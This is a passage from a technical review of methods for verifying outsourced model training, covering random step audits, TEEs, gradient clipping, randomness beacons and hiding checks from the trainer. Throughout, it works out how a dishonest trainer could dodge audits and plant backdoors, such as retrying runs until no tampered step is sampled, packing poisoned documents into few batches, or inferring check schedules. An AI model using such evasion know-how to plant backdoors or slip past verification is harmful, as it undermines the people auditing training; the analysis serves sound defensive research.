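The formula doesn't include the time between commitment and replay, so a late replay has the same chance of detection as an early one if two conditions hold until then.

The first assumption is that the trainer keeps the evidence. Su and colleagues list this among their assumptions, because a hash alone isn't enough to replay a step. The verifier must treat missing data as a failed check. If it drew another step instead, a trainer could delete the data for the steps it had tampered with and never be caught. But under this rule, an honest trainer can fail because of accidental data loss. If a storage system loses one record in 1,000, an audit of 1,000 steps will hit at least one lost record in 63% of honest runs, so an honest trainer needs backup copies.

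The second condition is secrecy. A verifier that draws its sample before a 25-hour run has to keep the list secret for 25 hours. It can avoid this by drawing the sample after the last commitment, when the trainer can no longer adapt its work to the sample.

Keeping the evidence also lets the client check again. In the example with 1,000 blocks, auditing ten more blocks raises the chance of detection from 65% to 88%. Some systems delete the unselected states early to save storage, which rules out a second audit.

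### Offline and online audits

An offline audit meets the secrecy condition almost automatically, because the client selects steps to check only after the provider has submitted every commitment. In an online audit, the checks run in a TEE on the provider's own machines while training continues. Jin and colleagues point out that the provider can see when the TEE starts, and may infer from this how often the client checks and whether it prefers certain parts of the run.

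Such preferences can raise the chance of detection. Jin and colleagues calculate detection probabilities for a provider that poisons a tenth of the 2,048 examples used to train Llama-3.1-8B. If each block covers four layers and eight steps, data enters the model through only 16 blocks, and the provider can fit the poisoned examples into two of them. A client that checks 20% of all blocks at random detects the poisoning with a probability of 35.9%. If it checks half as many blocks but takes them all from those 16, the probability rises to 97.8%, because it then checks about 13 of the 16. Random checks across the whole grid work better when tampering is widespread. If the provider skips half the steps, checking 5% of all blocks detects it with a probability of 99.3%.

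If a client checks some blocks more often than others, a provider that learns the pattern can tamper with the blocks that are checked less. Suppose the client checks each block in the lower half of the model with a probability of 1.9% and each block in the upper half with a probability of 0.1%. A provider that tampers with 50 blocks in each half has a 64% chance of being caught, but only a 10% chance if it tampers with 100 blocks in the upper half instead. The provider could soon notice the pattern, because after about 1,000 blocks it would have seen about ten checks, nearly all in the lower half.

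Jin and colleagues recommend changing the sampling strategy often enough to make earlier observations useless, and checking all blocks with equal probability when the client doesn't want to reveal a preference. But in this example, the client would have to change strategy after a few hundred blocks at most, and each new preference would begin to show in the same way. Checking all blocks with equal probability reveals no pattern, but the client loses the advantage of targeting its checks.

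Neither measure hides the overall rate of checking. If each block is drawn independently with the same probability p, knowing p doesn't help the provider get a given number of tampered blocks past the client, because earlier draws don't help it predict later ones. But it does help the provider decide how much to risk. A provider that knows p is 1% can tamper with ten blocks at about a 10% risk of being caught. If it had to allow for a p of 10%, that risk would be 65%. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues advise clients who target their checks to wait until training has finished. A client who audits during training gets earlier warnings but leaks this information, and the timing of individual checks can reveal more.

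### Where the random choice comes from

The simplest source of randomness is the verifier itself. In AFTUNE, the client draws random numbers on its own computer and doesn't reveal them to the provider until the audit. The client can change its strategy at will, and the provider can't influence the draw. However, nobody else can tell whether the draw was fair. A journal reader or a later buyer of the model would have to trust that the verifier didn't pass the list of steps to the trainer or pick steps it knew to be harmless.

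A verifiable random function lets others check such a draw. The holder of its secret key can turn an input into a random-looking number, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this is the only number possible for that input. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to check the answers of language models that run on strangers' computers. The computers first post hash-tree roots of their intermediate results. A central scheduler then feeds these roots into the function to determine which values the computers must reveal. The scheduler cannot choose the result, but it can compute the selection before anyone else. If it colludes with one of the computers, it could therefore tell that computer, before the computer posts its root, which values it would have to reveal.

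In their security analysis, Wang and colleagues derive the positions to check from an ordinary hash of all the posted roots and state that no party can predict them when it commits. This holds for a party that posts before the others, but the last party to post can see all the other roots, try different versions of its own, and post the one that selects the positions it prefers.

Su and colleagues close this gap with a public random value that doesn't yet exist when the trainer commits. After training, the trainer posts hash-tree roots for the final model and for the saved states. The protocol then computes

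seed = H(label ‖ root of the final model ‖ root of the saved states ‖ later public value)

and uses the seed to draw the intervals. The public value can be the hash of a later block in a blockchain or the output of a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm the selection, and the trainer cannot try out roots in advance because one ingredient is missing. The parties still have to agree beforehand which public value counts. Whoever produces the blocks of a blockchain can sometimes discard a block whose hash it dislikes, so a trainer with influence over block production may get a second draw.

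This suits an offline audit, which needs one value for the whole run. An online audit that decides on each step separately would need a new value after every commitment. If steps take less than a second, waiting for that value could slow training.

### Computing the selection from the commitment

Liu and Sharma avoid the wait by using the record to select which steps to check. For each step, their system hashes together the run's single-use number, the previous record, the entry for the state and data before the update, and the entry for the state after it. A random-number generator turns the hash into a number between 0 and 1, and the system replays the step if this number is at most p. The number depends on the step's result, so the trainer cannot know the number before producing that result.

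Without further protection, a trainer that can compute the hash can retry until a tampered step is not selected for checking. After each failed attempt, it changes one parameter slightly and computes a new hash. At p = 1%, this takes 1.01 attempts per step on average. Selecting the steps for a whole run at once from the final commitment would hardly be safer. With 1,000 tampered steps, the trainer would need about 23,000 attempts, but each requires only a few new hashes, so a computer could finish all of them in well under a second.

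Liu and Sharma therefore mix a secret of their attesting program into the hash. The program changes the secret after each use, so the trainer gets one number per step and cannot ask for another. Restoring an earlier copy of the program's memory would also restore the old secret, so the protection depends on Liu and Sharma's assumption that nobody can copy or manipulate the program.

A trainer can still abandon the run and start again. For this case, the paper's proof assumes that the verifier registers one attempt for each single-use number and treats an abandoned run as rejected. The paper also argues that nobody could afford this strategy, because at p = 1% a trainer would need 1/0.01 = 100 full training runs on average to get one that passes.

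This calculation is wrong because 100 is the average number of draws until the system selects a given step, whereas a cheating trainer needs a run in which the system selects none of the tampered steps. With k tampered steps, a run escapes detection with probability (1 − p)^k, so the trainer needs an average of 1/(1 − p)^k runs.

| Tampered steps | Chance that a run escapes at p = 1% | Average number of runs until one escapes |
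|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 2.7 |
| 458 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 |

A trainer that tampers with a single step nearly always escapes detection on its first attempt, and would need 100 attempts only if it tampered with about 458 steps. A failed attempt also doesn't have to take a full run, because the system issues the challenge for each step as the next one begins. A trainer can therefore tamper with the first 100 steps, stop as soon as one of them is selected, and start over. On average, it would restart 1.7 times and waste fewer than 200 steps in a run of 100,000.

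The protection comes from counting attempts, but counting them per single-use number is not enough if a rejected trainer can request a new number. The verifier has to allow only one attempt per job, or at least publish abandoned attempts so that others can judge them. Either rule causes trouble for honest trainers, because long training runs sometimes crash. A crashed run would have to continue from its last signed record, without a fresh draw for any step already recorded.

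### Detection measured and detection proved

Liu and Sharma tested their system with 1% of updates checked. They replaced declared training sequences with undeclared ones, added undeclared sequences, or left out declared ones, varying the number of tokens affected in each case. The system almost always detected changes that earlier research had found large enough to poison a model, and detection rates matched the predicted rates almost exactly. A statistical method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, which looks for signs that a model has memorized its declared data, detected fewer changes and could not reliably find added data.

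These results hold for alterations spread evenly over the run, which favours the verifier. If a trainer replaces 1,000 sequences, each in a different step, k is 1,000 and detection is practically certain. If it puts 100 of them in each altered step, k is 10 and the chance of detection drops to about 10%.

Their theorem covers any kind of tampering, including the kind that is hardest to detect. When the system replays a selected step, it compares the full optimizer state, the fingerprint of the parameters and one randomly chosen parameter. A trainer can overwrite parameters after an otherwise honest step, leave the optimizer state alone and choose the changes so that every weighted sum in the fingerprint stays the same. Then only the single random parameter can expose it. If the model has M parameters and the smallest hidden change affects g of them, the replay recognizes the change with a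 probability of at least g/M. Leaving out the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography, the theorem states that

P(escape) ≤ (1 − p × g/M)^k

This is the sampling formula with d = g/M. In the earlier example of a row with 4,096 parameters and 41 weighted sums, g is 42. The table shows the results for the paper's largest model, which has 2.02 billion parameters, if p is 1% and the fingerprint misses the change.

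| Hidden change in each tampered step | Parameters changed | Chance of catching one tampered step | Chance of detection with 100,000 tampered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 42 | 1 in 4.8 billion | 0.002% |
| One full row | 4,096 | 1 in 49 million | 0.2% |
| One matrix of 4,096 rows | 16.8 million | 1 in 12,000 | 99.98% |
| All parameters | 2.02 billion | 1 in 100 | over 99.99% |

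At this scale, the theorem guarantees only a 0.002% chance of detecting a trainer who makes the smallest hidden change in every step of a 100,000-step run. Raising the number of sums to 2,048 per row, half the number of parameters, increases that guarantee only to 0.1%. These figures don't show whether changing 42 parameters per step could do any damage. Overwriting a whole matrix in a single step certainly could, and if the fingerprint missed it, the change would still go unnoticed 11,999 times out of 12,000.

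The experiments gave much better results because they tested easier cases. Altered data changes the parameters in ways the fingerprint detects, and also changes the optimizer's running averages if it keeps any. The replay then detects every tampered step it covers, so d is 1 and the plain formula applies. The measurements matched predictions that must have come from this formula, since the worst-case bound would have put the chance of detection close to zero.

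In one experiment, Liu and Sharma tried to evade the fingerprint by optimizing changes to a trained model of 100 million parameters, allowing only directions that leave the weighted sums unchanged. In exact arithmetic, the fingerprint could not have detected these changes, but it flagged every one. Rounding is probably the reason, because parameters with limited precision can rarely make the sums cancel completely, and the test flagged relative differences as small as 0.001%. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not account for this effect. The experiment also used a finished model, whose fingerprint the verifier always compares with the record. For a step in the middle of a run, the system compares the fingerprint with a replay only if it has selected that step.

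None of the experiments tested a change to a handful of parameters during training, the case that makes the bound so weak. Comparing all parameters in each selected step, as the system already compares all of the optimizer state, would set d to 1 for every kind of tampering and restore the 1% chance of catching each tampered step.

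## Limiting what a tampered step can do before it is checked

Sampling works against a trainer who has to tamper with many steps, but some attacks need only one. As Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2022), in *GINN*, the published version of *GOAT*, point out, a trainer can work honestly until the end and then swap in a backdoored model with the last update. It doesn't even have to overwrite any parameters. Let θ be the current parameters, θ* those of the backdoored model and η the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the trainer reports the false gradient (θ − θ*)/η, and the update becomes

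θ − η × (θ − θ*)/η = θ*

A dishonest trainer can move a parameter from 2 to 5 in a single step at a learning rate of 0.1 by reporting a gradient of −30. A verifier who checks 10% of steps misses this attack nine times out of ten. If there is a limit on how far one step can move the model, the same damage takes many steps, and the verifier has a chance to catch the trainer at each one.

### A TEE that applies every update

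GOAT, which Asvadishirehjini and colleagues presented in 2020, enforces such a limit by letting the GPU compute gradients but not change the model. They assume that the attacker controls the GPU, the main memory and the operating system, and knows the network, the training method and the inputs. Only the TEE is out of reach. Training then runs as follows:

1. The client confirms which program the TEE is running and sends it the key to the training data. The TEE decrypts and validates the data and sets the initial parameters.
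2. For each step, the TEE supplies the random seeds that determine the batch and any other element of chance in the network.
3. The GPU processes the batch and returns the gradients.
4. The TEE clips the gradients, updates the parameters and saves an authenticated copy of the new state outside its own memory.
5. The TEE decides at random whether to check the step. If so, it saves the intermediate results and adds the step to a queue while the GPU continues.
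6. When the step's turn comes, the TEE loads the state from before the step, regenerates the batch and the seeds, recomputes the gradients and compares them with the GPU's report.

Clipping in the fourth step limits every number in the gradient to a narrow interval from −c to c. Engineers originally used it to keep training stable when gradients became very large. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, clipping prevents any parameter from moving by more than ηc in one step or kηc in k steps.

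In the one-parameter example from the first section, the state before the step is (2, 0.5), the learning rate η is 0.1 and the momentum factor is 0.9. A trainer can raise the parameter to 2.3 in one step by reporting a gradient of −3.45. If the TEE clips gradients at 1, the trainer can raise the parameter to at most 2.055 after one step, 2.205 after two and 2.439 after three, so reaching 2.3 takes three steps. With a limit of 0.1, it takes 14. Momentum weakens the limit somewhat, because a false gradient continues to push the parameter in later steps. One gradient at the limit c moves the parameter by ηc × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10ηc in total.

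This protection depends on the TEE applying every update itself. In AFTUNE and Witnesses, the trainer applies the updates, so it could break a clipping rule in any step that the verifier doesn't select. But a TEE that applies every update has to receive all the gradients and go through all the parameters at each step. This is little work for a small image classifier, but a large language model may not fit in the TEE.

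### The check probability in GOAT's theorem

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues calculate how many steps the TEE has to check. Let N be the number of steps, q the share of them that the trainer tampers with, and g the required chance of catching at least one. If the TEE makes ⌈Np⌉ checks and each has a probability of 1 − q of landing on an honest step, all of them miss with probability (1 − q)^⌈Np⌉. This must not exceed 1 − g. Taking logarithms and allowing for the rounding gives their first theorem:

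p > (1/N) × (ln(1 − g) / ln(1 − q) − 1)

For 10,000 steps, a goal of 99.9% and tampering in a tenth of the steps, ln(0.001)/ln(0.9) is 65.6. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.65%. (The allowance for rounding is slightly too generous, since this p can result in 65 checks, which detect tampering with a probability of 99.89%. The goal requires 66.)

The proof assumes that each step is corrupted independently with probability q. An actual trainer can choose how many steps to tamper with and which ones. The last column of the table shows the check probability the TEE needs against a trainer who tampers with exactly the stated number of steps, if the TEE decides separately whether to check each step.

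| Share of steps tampered with | Number in 10,000 steps | Check probability from the theorem | Check probability for exactly that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.65% | 0.69% |
| 1% | 100 | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 69% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 691% | 99.9% |

The independence assumption matters little when tampering is frequent. It also doesn't matter whether the trainer tampers with consecutive or scattered steps, as long as the checks are random and the trainer can't predict them. But when tampering is rare, the coin tosses produce many runs with little or no tampering. In the last row, 37% of runs contain no tampered step, so no amount of checking could detect tampering 99.9% of the time, and the theorem gives an impossible 691%.

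An error in the 2020 paper shows how easily a percentage can hide the number of tampered steps. The paper says that checking about 10% of steps will catch a trainer who tampers with five steps in 100,000 with a probability above 99.9%. The correct probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In *GINN*, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues changed the example to 70 steps in a million, which checking 10% of steps does catch with 99.9% probability. The share of tampered steps rose only from 0.005% to 0.007%, but their number rose fourteenfold.

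### Backdoor attacks under clipping

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tested how many steps a backdoor takes when the TEE clips gradients. They attacked image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR10 (small pictures of animals and objects). The attacker trained honestly for 20%, 50% or 90% of the run, then added images with a trigger pattern to each batch and labelled them all as the same class. Once the backdoor worked well enough, the attacker returned to honest training, resuming the attack if the backdoor began to weaken.

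The clipping limit was 0.0001 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.0005 for CIFAR10. The attack succeeded on 267 of more than 600 models, where success meant recognizing the trigger at least 85% of the time and classifying at least 95% of clean images correctly, or 90% for CIFAR10. A large multicoloured pattern worked best as a trigger, whereas colour filters over the whole image took many more steps to learn. Batches with more than half their images poisoned were effective, but poisoning more than 90% could harm both clean accuracy and the backdoor. Attacks at randomly chosen steps failed.

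In the paper's charts, catching the successful attacks 99.9% of the time requires a check probability of up to roughly 4% for MNIST, 6% for GTSRB and 20% for CIFAR10. A required 20% probability corresponds to an attack of about 31 steps.

Clipping alone can't explain the results on MNIST and GTSRB, because those models used the Adam optimizer. Adam divides its running average of the gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size, so making all gradients ten times smaller leaves the update almost unchanged. The low learning rates in these tests, 0.0001 and 0.00005, probably account for much of the results.

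The attackers were also weaker than the threat model allows. They computed correct gradients on poisoned batches, although an attacker who controls the GPU can report any gradient. Such an attacker could train a backdoored model separately and push every parameter towards it at the full clipping limit in each step. The number of steps would then depend only on the distance between the two models divided by ηc. The measured step counts are therefore enough for an attack, but a better attack might need fewer.

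### Speed and the price of tight limits

The papers report speedups of 2 to 20 times over training entirely inside the TEE. Part of the speedup comes from a faster way to check matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in a step. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the TEE draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes only if the error, AB − C, multiplied by r happens to be zero. For square matrices with 4,096 rows, the check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

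Asvadishirehjini and colleagues put the chance of missing a false step at less than 1/|S|^(mt), where m is the number of matrix products in the step, t is the number of tests per product, and |S| is the size of the set the random numbers come from. But only t tests can catch a trainer who falsifies just one product, so the exponent should be t, though the chance is still negligible if the set is large.

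On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method made checking about 2.2 times as fast for the VGG networks but only about 1.2 times as fast for the ResNets. The rest of the gain comes from checking fewer steps. If the TEE checks a tenth of them, the calculated speedup for VGG rises from 2.2 to 22 times, excluding the time the GPU needs. The GPU trained ResNet34 at about 60 images per second, while the TEE could check 1.79 per second, so a single TEE keeps up only if the check probability stays below 3%.

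Clipping also has to avoid harming honest training. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues trained 30 ResNet56 models on CIFAR10 without an attack, using a clipping limit of 0.001, a limit of 0.0005, or no limit. At a learning rate of 0.1, the clipped models ended up about as accurate as the unclipped ones. For a harder test in *GINN*, the researchers retrained about half the parameters of ResNet34 on ImageNet and planted a backdoor affecting 10 or 50 of the categories.

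| Categories attacked | Clipping limit | Accuracy on clean images | Success rate of the trigger | Tampered steps | Check probability for 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or 2 | 71% | 100% | 280 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 57% | 99% | 2,540 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 5 or 2 | 71% | 93% | 181 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 57% | 92% | 1,380 | 0.5% |

The tight limit made the attacks take seven to nine times as long, but it also lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Without an attack, the model reached about 72% with a loose limit and 61% with the tight one. According to the paper, the loose limits also prolonged the attack, but the results for limits of 5 and 2 are identical, which suggests that neither affected it. The paper has no successful run without clipping to compare against, because unclipped training was unstable and barely reached 1% accuracy.

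A loose limit would hardly slow down an attacker who makes up gradients. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a limit of 5, each parameter can move by 0.25 in a single step, which is more than the typical size of a parameter in such a network. With a limit of 0.0005, it can move by only 0.000025, so a change of 0.01 takes 400 steps. On ImageNet, the limit that would stop a one-step attack also lowers accuracy in honest training by 11 points. The experiments in both papers used only image classifiers, so they don't show the trade-off between security and accuracy for language models.

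### The fewest blocks an attack can touch

AFTUNE has no limit on the size of an update. Instead, Jin and colleagues estimate how many blocks a trainer has to falsify for different kinds of attack, assuming that it packs its changes into as few as possible:

- A trainer who skips a share of the steps changes the same share of all blocks.
- If it replaces a share α of the M training examples, it needs αM/(S_b × B_S) blocks, rounded up, where S_b is the number of examples per batch and B_S the number of steps per block.
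- To replace or alter a share α of the L layers in a single step, it needs αL/B_L blocks, rounded up, where B_L is the number of layers per block.

The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with blocks of four layers and eight steps. The block counts in the second column follow from the published probabilities.

| Attack | Blocks falsified | Share of blocks checked at random | Chance of detection |
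|---|---|---|---|
| Skip a quarter of the steps | a quarter of all blocks | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replace the whole model in one step | 9 | 20% | 87.3% |
| Replace three quarters of the layers in one step | 7 | 20% | 79.6% |
| Alter 20% of the parameters in one step | 2 | 30% | 51.4% |
| Alter 10% of the parameters in one step | 1 | 50% | 50.0% |

Smaller blocks help against changes to many layers. With two layers per block, the last two probabilities rise to 76.3% and 74.9%. Smaller blocks don't help against a trainer who alters one layer in one step, because that change affects only one block however small the blocks are. The estimates assume an attack size and don't show how small an attack can be and still work. Jin and colleagues therefore advise clients to consider how much tampering would be worthwhile for the trainer. This helps against a provider who wants to save money by substituting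 a cheaper model, since replacing a few layers saves little, but it doesn't give a lower bound on the tampering needed to plant a backdoor.

For poisoned data, Jin and colleagues start from P-Trojan, a published backdoor attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. At 16 examples per batch, these fill 88 steps, or 22 blocks of four steps. Checking a random 10% of the blocks where data enters the model detects the attack with 90% probability. With eight steps per block, the poison fills only 11 blocks and the probability falls to 69%. Both figures assume that the attack still works when whole batches consist of poison. If the trainer poisons only half of each batch, which the image tests suggest may be wiser, the attack takes 176 steps, or 44 blocks of four steps, and checking 10% of the blocks detects it with 99% probability.

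### What 250 poisoned documents imply about steps

Later research on language models found attacks that need much less poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

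If an attack needs the same number of documents in a longer run, the tampered share of steps shrinks as the run grows, which undermines any estimate that assumes a fixed share. The chance of detection at a given check probability stays the same because it depends on k, the number of tampered steps, but the verifier has to replay more steps to maintain that check probability.

k also depends on how many poisoned documents the trainer puts in each step. A trainer who swaps one document into each of 250 steps has a 92% chance of being caught at a check probability of 1%. Packing the same documents into full batches of 16 reduces k to 16 and the chance to 15%. Training from scratch often uses batches large enough to hold all 250 documents at once, which would reduce k to 1. The backdoor might not survive this, because one large update on poisoned text doesn't have the same effect as many small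 ones spread over the run.

The result also does not set a minimum for a dishonest trainer. Souly and colleagues studied an outsider who can add documents to the training data but has no control over the training. If those documents are part of the agreed data set, k is zero. A trainer can alter gradients or parameters directly, so without an enforced limit on updates, the only safe assumption is that k is 1.

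### Screening every step as it happens

Another way to limit the damage is to check every step lightly as it happens and leave the thorough check for later. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) does this for models trained by many independent volunteers over the internet. Each volunteer's machine, or worker, handles a few neighbouring layers (pipeline parallelism), and several workers handle the same layers with different batches. Workers pass activations forward to the next layers and gradients back to the previous ones, so one false message can corrupt everything that follows. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject relying on random checks alone because some attacks ruin training within a few steps.

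They route all messages through trusted verifier nodes, which don't repeat any of the work. For each stage s, a node keeps a running average of what the workers send:

mₜ = β × mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × (average of the workers' messages at step t)

With β = 0.9, a running average of 1.0 and a new average of 1.2, the updated running average is 1.02. The node compares each message with the previous running average in four ways, including the mean absolute difference and the share of numbers whose sign has flipped. It flags a message whose distance from the average is unusual compared with those of recent honest messages. In the basic test, a distance is unusual if it is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) from the median of those recent distances. The node then adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare.

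The node leaves flagged messages out of the running average. It bans a worker immediately if its message exceeds the threshold by a factor of 100, and otherwise after five violations. A worker can clear a violation by completing 100 clean steps. To keep training going, the node can send the stored average gradient in place of a suspicious one.

In the main tests, 128 workers trained a 600-million-parameter language model for 5,000 steps, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. Without an attack, the model's validation loss (its error on held-out text) was 3.82.

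| Attack | Malicious workers caught | Share of banned workers that were malicious | Loss with screening | Loss without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 89% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Random noise added to activations | 92% | 85% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients replaced by noise in the normal range | 79% | 100% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
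| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Many of the successful bans took six or seven steps, but bans for noise within the normal range took 211 on average. The screening missed reversed gradients completely, probably because gradients scatter around zero and look much the same with their signs reversed. It also missed random sign flips in the gradients, which raised the loss to between 3.94 and 3.99. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught none of the workers that added noise to activations. It caught all those that sent old activations, but five of the eight workers banned in that test were honest. These results don't fit the paper's claim of detection scores consistently above 90%, although the undetected attacks did far less damage than the worst ones the screening stopped.

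Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that workers who stay below a fixed threshold can shift the point where training settles only by an amount proportional to that threshold. Like clipping, the threshold limits what an undetected message can do. But the theorem only covers how well training converges. A backdoored model can still converge well, so the theorem doesn't rule out backdoors, which the paper explicitly leaves to future work.

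The method relies on conditions that a client of a single cloud provider cannot meet. All workers must be honest for the first 1,000 training steps, the first and last stages must stay honest throughout, and every stage must have an honest majority. The paper gives a bound on how many malicious workers the system can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. For the paper's own arrangement of 16 stages with eight workers each, this bound is below zero for a guarantee that holds with 99% probability. If 32 of the 128 workers were malicious and placed at random, at least one stage would lack an honest majority about 84% of the time. This could not happen in the paper's tests, because each stage had exactly two malicious workers.

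A provider that runs all the machines also supplies all the messages that make up the average, so it could begin with slightly false values and drift further without ever standing out from that average. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested workers who tracked the average themselves and drifted away from it. The nodes caught every one, but three quarters of the workers at each stage were honest.

Screened steps therefore still need later replay, for two reasons. Tampering can look statistically normal, as when a batch contains a few dozen poisoned documents, so a random sample of the steps that raised no alarm must be replayed. An honest worker can also send an unusual message because its batch is unusual, so flagged steps must be replayed to establish whether the worker cheated. Such replays could have cleared the honest workers whom the nodes banned from the 1.2-billion-parameter run.

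## Hiding from the trainer whether a check was triggered

Replays that run during training leave traces on the trainer's machines. A trainer that notices a trace can't undo a commitment it has already made, but it can use what it learns to choose which later steps to tamper with. Hiding the traces can add almost no overhead or nearly double the length of a run. Whether hiding them is worth the overhead depends mainly on how the verifier selects steps.

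### What a check looks like from outside

A trainer who can't look inside the TEE still controls the rest of the machine, as in the threat model of Asvadishirehjini and colleagues, and can watch for these signals:

| Signal | Why a check causes it | What the trainer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A longer step | Training waits while the system prepares the replay | The verifier selected a step it has just committed |
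| A TEE call | The replay runs inside the TEE | A check is running, and how long it takes |
| A state copy | The system saves data only for selected steps | Which step the verifier selected |
| Memory held longer | The old state has to survive until the replay ends | Which step, and when its replay finishes |
| A read from storage | The TEE loads the step's recorded inputs | Which step or block |
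| A full queue | Checks arrive faster than the TEE can finish them | The verifier has little capacity left |

Reads from storage reveal the most because they identify the step. In AFTUNE, the provider stores the recorded data, so a TEE that checks a block has to request exactly that block from the provider. The duration of a replay is also a clue to where the step falls between saves. If the system saves the training state every five steps, replaying the last step before a save takes five times as long as replaying the first step after one.

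If the verifier skips checks when its queue is full, a trainer that can see this would know that it can tamper with the next step without being caught.

Verdicts can also reveal whether a step was checked. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system for training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one training example. The GPU computes gradients, and a TEE recomputes them for a random selection of steps. The TEE keeps its schedule secret, so an attacker doesn't know in advance which steps it will check. But it stops training when it finds a deviation. If a verdict normally takes five minutes, an attacker who tampers with a step and sees training continue for an hour can conclude that the step wasn't checked.

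### When the signal matters

If the verifier checks each step independently with the same published probability, seeing one check doesn't help the trainer predict the next, so hiding the checks doesn't improve the chance of detection.

A trainer who can see which steps are checked can quickly learn about a secret check probability. At a rate of 10%, the chance that the first 44 steps of a run all go unchecked is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%, so a trainer who sees this can be fairly sure that the rate is lower. If the true rate is 1%, the trainer has a 64% chance of seeing this, and 44 steps take about 40 seconds at 0.9 seconds per step. A verifier who leaves the checks visible should therefore choose a rate that would deter a trainer who knows it.

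Fixed quotas are much more vulnerable. Suppose the verifier checks exactly one step in every 100, and the trainer wants to tamper with about half of the steps. The table shows the trainer's chance of being caught in one 100-step period.

| Selection | Checks hidden | Checks visible |
|---|---|---|
| One random step in every 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Each step with a probability of 1% | 39.5% | 39.5% |

A hidden quota works better than independent selection because it guarantees a check in every period. But if the trainer can see when the check happens, it can work honestly until then and tamper with the rest of the period. With periods of 100 steps, that leaves an average of 49.5 steps to tamper with, so over 100,000 steps the trainer could falsify almost half the run without any risk. This only works if the trainer learns of the check before the period ends. A trace that appears only after a five-minute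 replay comes about 355 steps too late.

A quota for the whole run has the same weakness near the end. If the verifier draws 1,000 of 100,000 steps at random, about 99 steps follow the last selected one on average. A trainer who has counted 1,000 checks can swap in a backdoored model at any of those remaining steps. A verifier who wants a guaranteed minimum number of checks can select steps independently during the run and, if there are too few, draw the rest after the last commitment.

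In an offline audit like that of Jin and colleagues, the trainer sees no sign of a check until it has committed to everything. Those signs can still matter if the same client returns with another job. If the trainer saw that the first audit mostly read blocks where data enters the model, it could tamper with other blocks next time.

### Five defences, from the cheapest to the most expensive

1. Move the check off the training path. The next step starts at once, and the replay runs on hardware that the training doesn't use. AFTUNE's replays, for example, run in TEEs on ordinary processors and leave the GPUs free. This removes the longest delays and makes training faster, so a verifier would want it even if hiding didn't matter.

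2. Do the visible preparation on every step. A state copy gives nothing away if the system makes one for every step. Keeping every copy equally long is harder. If a replay takes 318.8 seconds and a step 0.9, the system would have to hold about 355 copies at once. For a model with 28 gigabytes of parameters, that is about 10 terabytes.

3. Release verdicts in batches on a fixed schedule. With one report per hour, the trainer can't tell when a replay finished. Each report should give only a single result for the whole batch, because a list of passed steps would reveal which ones the verifier checked. The price is a later warning. A verdict waits half an hour on average, during which the trainer completes another 2,000 steps at 0.9 seconds each. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* goes further for successful runs and releases the model and its certificate only after all queued checks have finished.

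4. Add dummy checks. The system imitates the visible part of a check on steps that the verifier didn't select. Suppose the verifier makes one real check per 100 steps, and every other step has a one in eleven chance of a dummy, so that about ten steps in 100 show a delay. If five of the first 50 steps show one, there is a 52% chance that the real check has already happened. The trainer would have assumed 50% without looking. The number of dummies has to vary, because otherwise the trainer could count to ten and know that the check was over.

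5. Pad every step to the longest case. Unselected steps wait until a selected one would have finished, so all of them take equally long.

Dummy checks are only useful if they take less compute than real ones. If the trainer can watch how busy the TEE is, a convincing dummy has to keep it busy for as long as a replay would, and the verifier could run a real check with the same compute.

### What padding costs

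If a step takes c milliseconds, a check adds a visible delay of w milliseconds, and the verifier selects each step with probability p, the average step takes

c + pw without padding, and c + w with padding.

Padding therefore adds (1 − p)w to the average step. With a step of 100 milliseconds and a delay of 80 milliseconds on 1% of steps, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Average step | Time for 100,000 steps | What step times reveal |
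|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 ms | 2 h 47 min | – |
| Visible delay, no padding | 100.8 ms | 2 h 48 min | Every check |
| Dummy delays on another 9% of steps | 108 ms | 3 h | Ten possible checks for each real one |
| Full padding | 180 ms | 5 h | Nothing |
| All but 4 ms moved off the path, then padded | 104 ms | 2 h 53 min | Nothing |

Lowering the check probability doesn't reduce the overhead of padding. At p = 0.1%, the padded step still takes 180 milliseconds. Moving the check off the training path should come first because it shortens the visible delay, which reduces the padding overhead from 80% to 4%.

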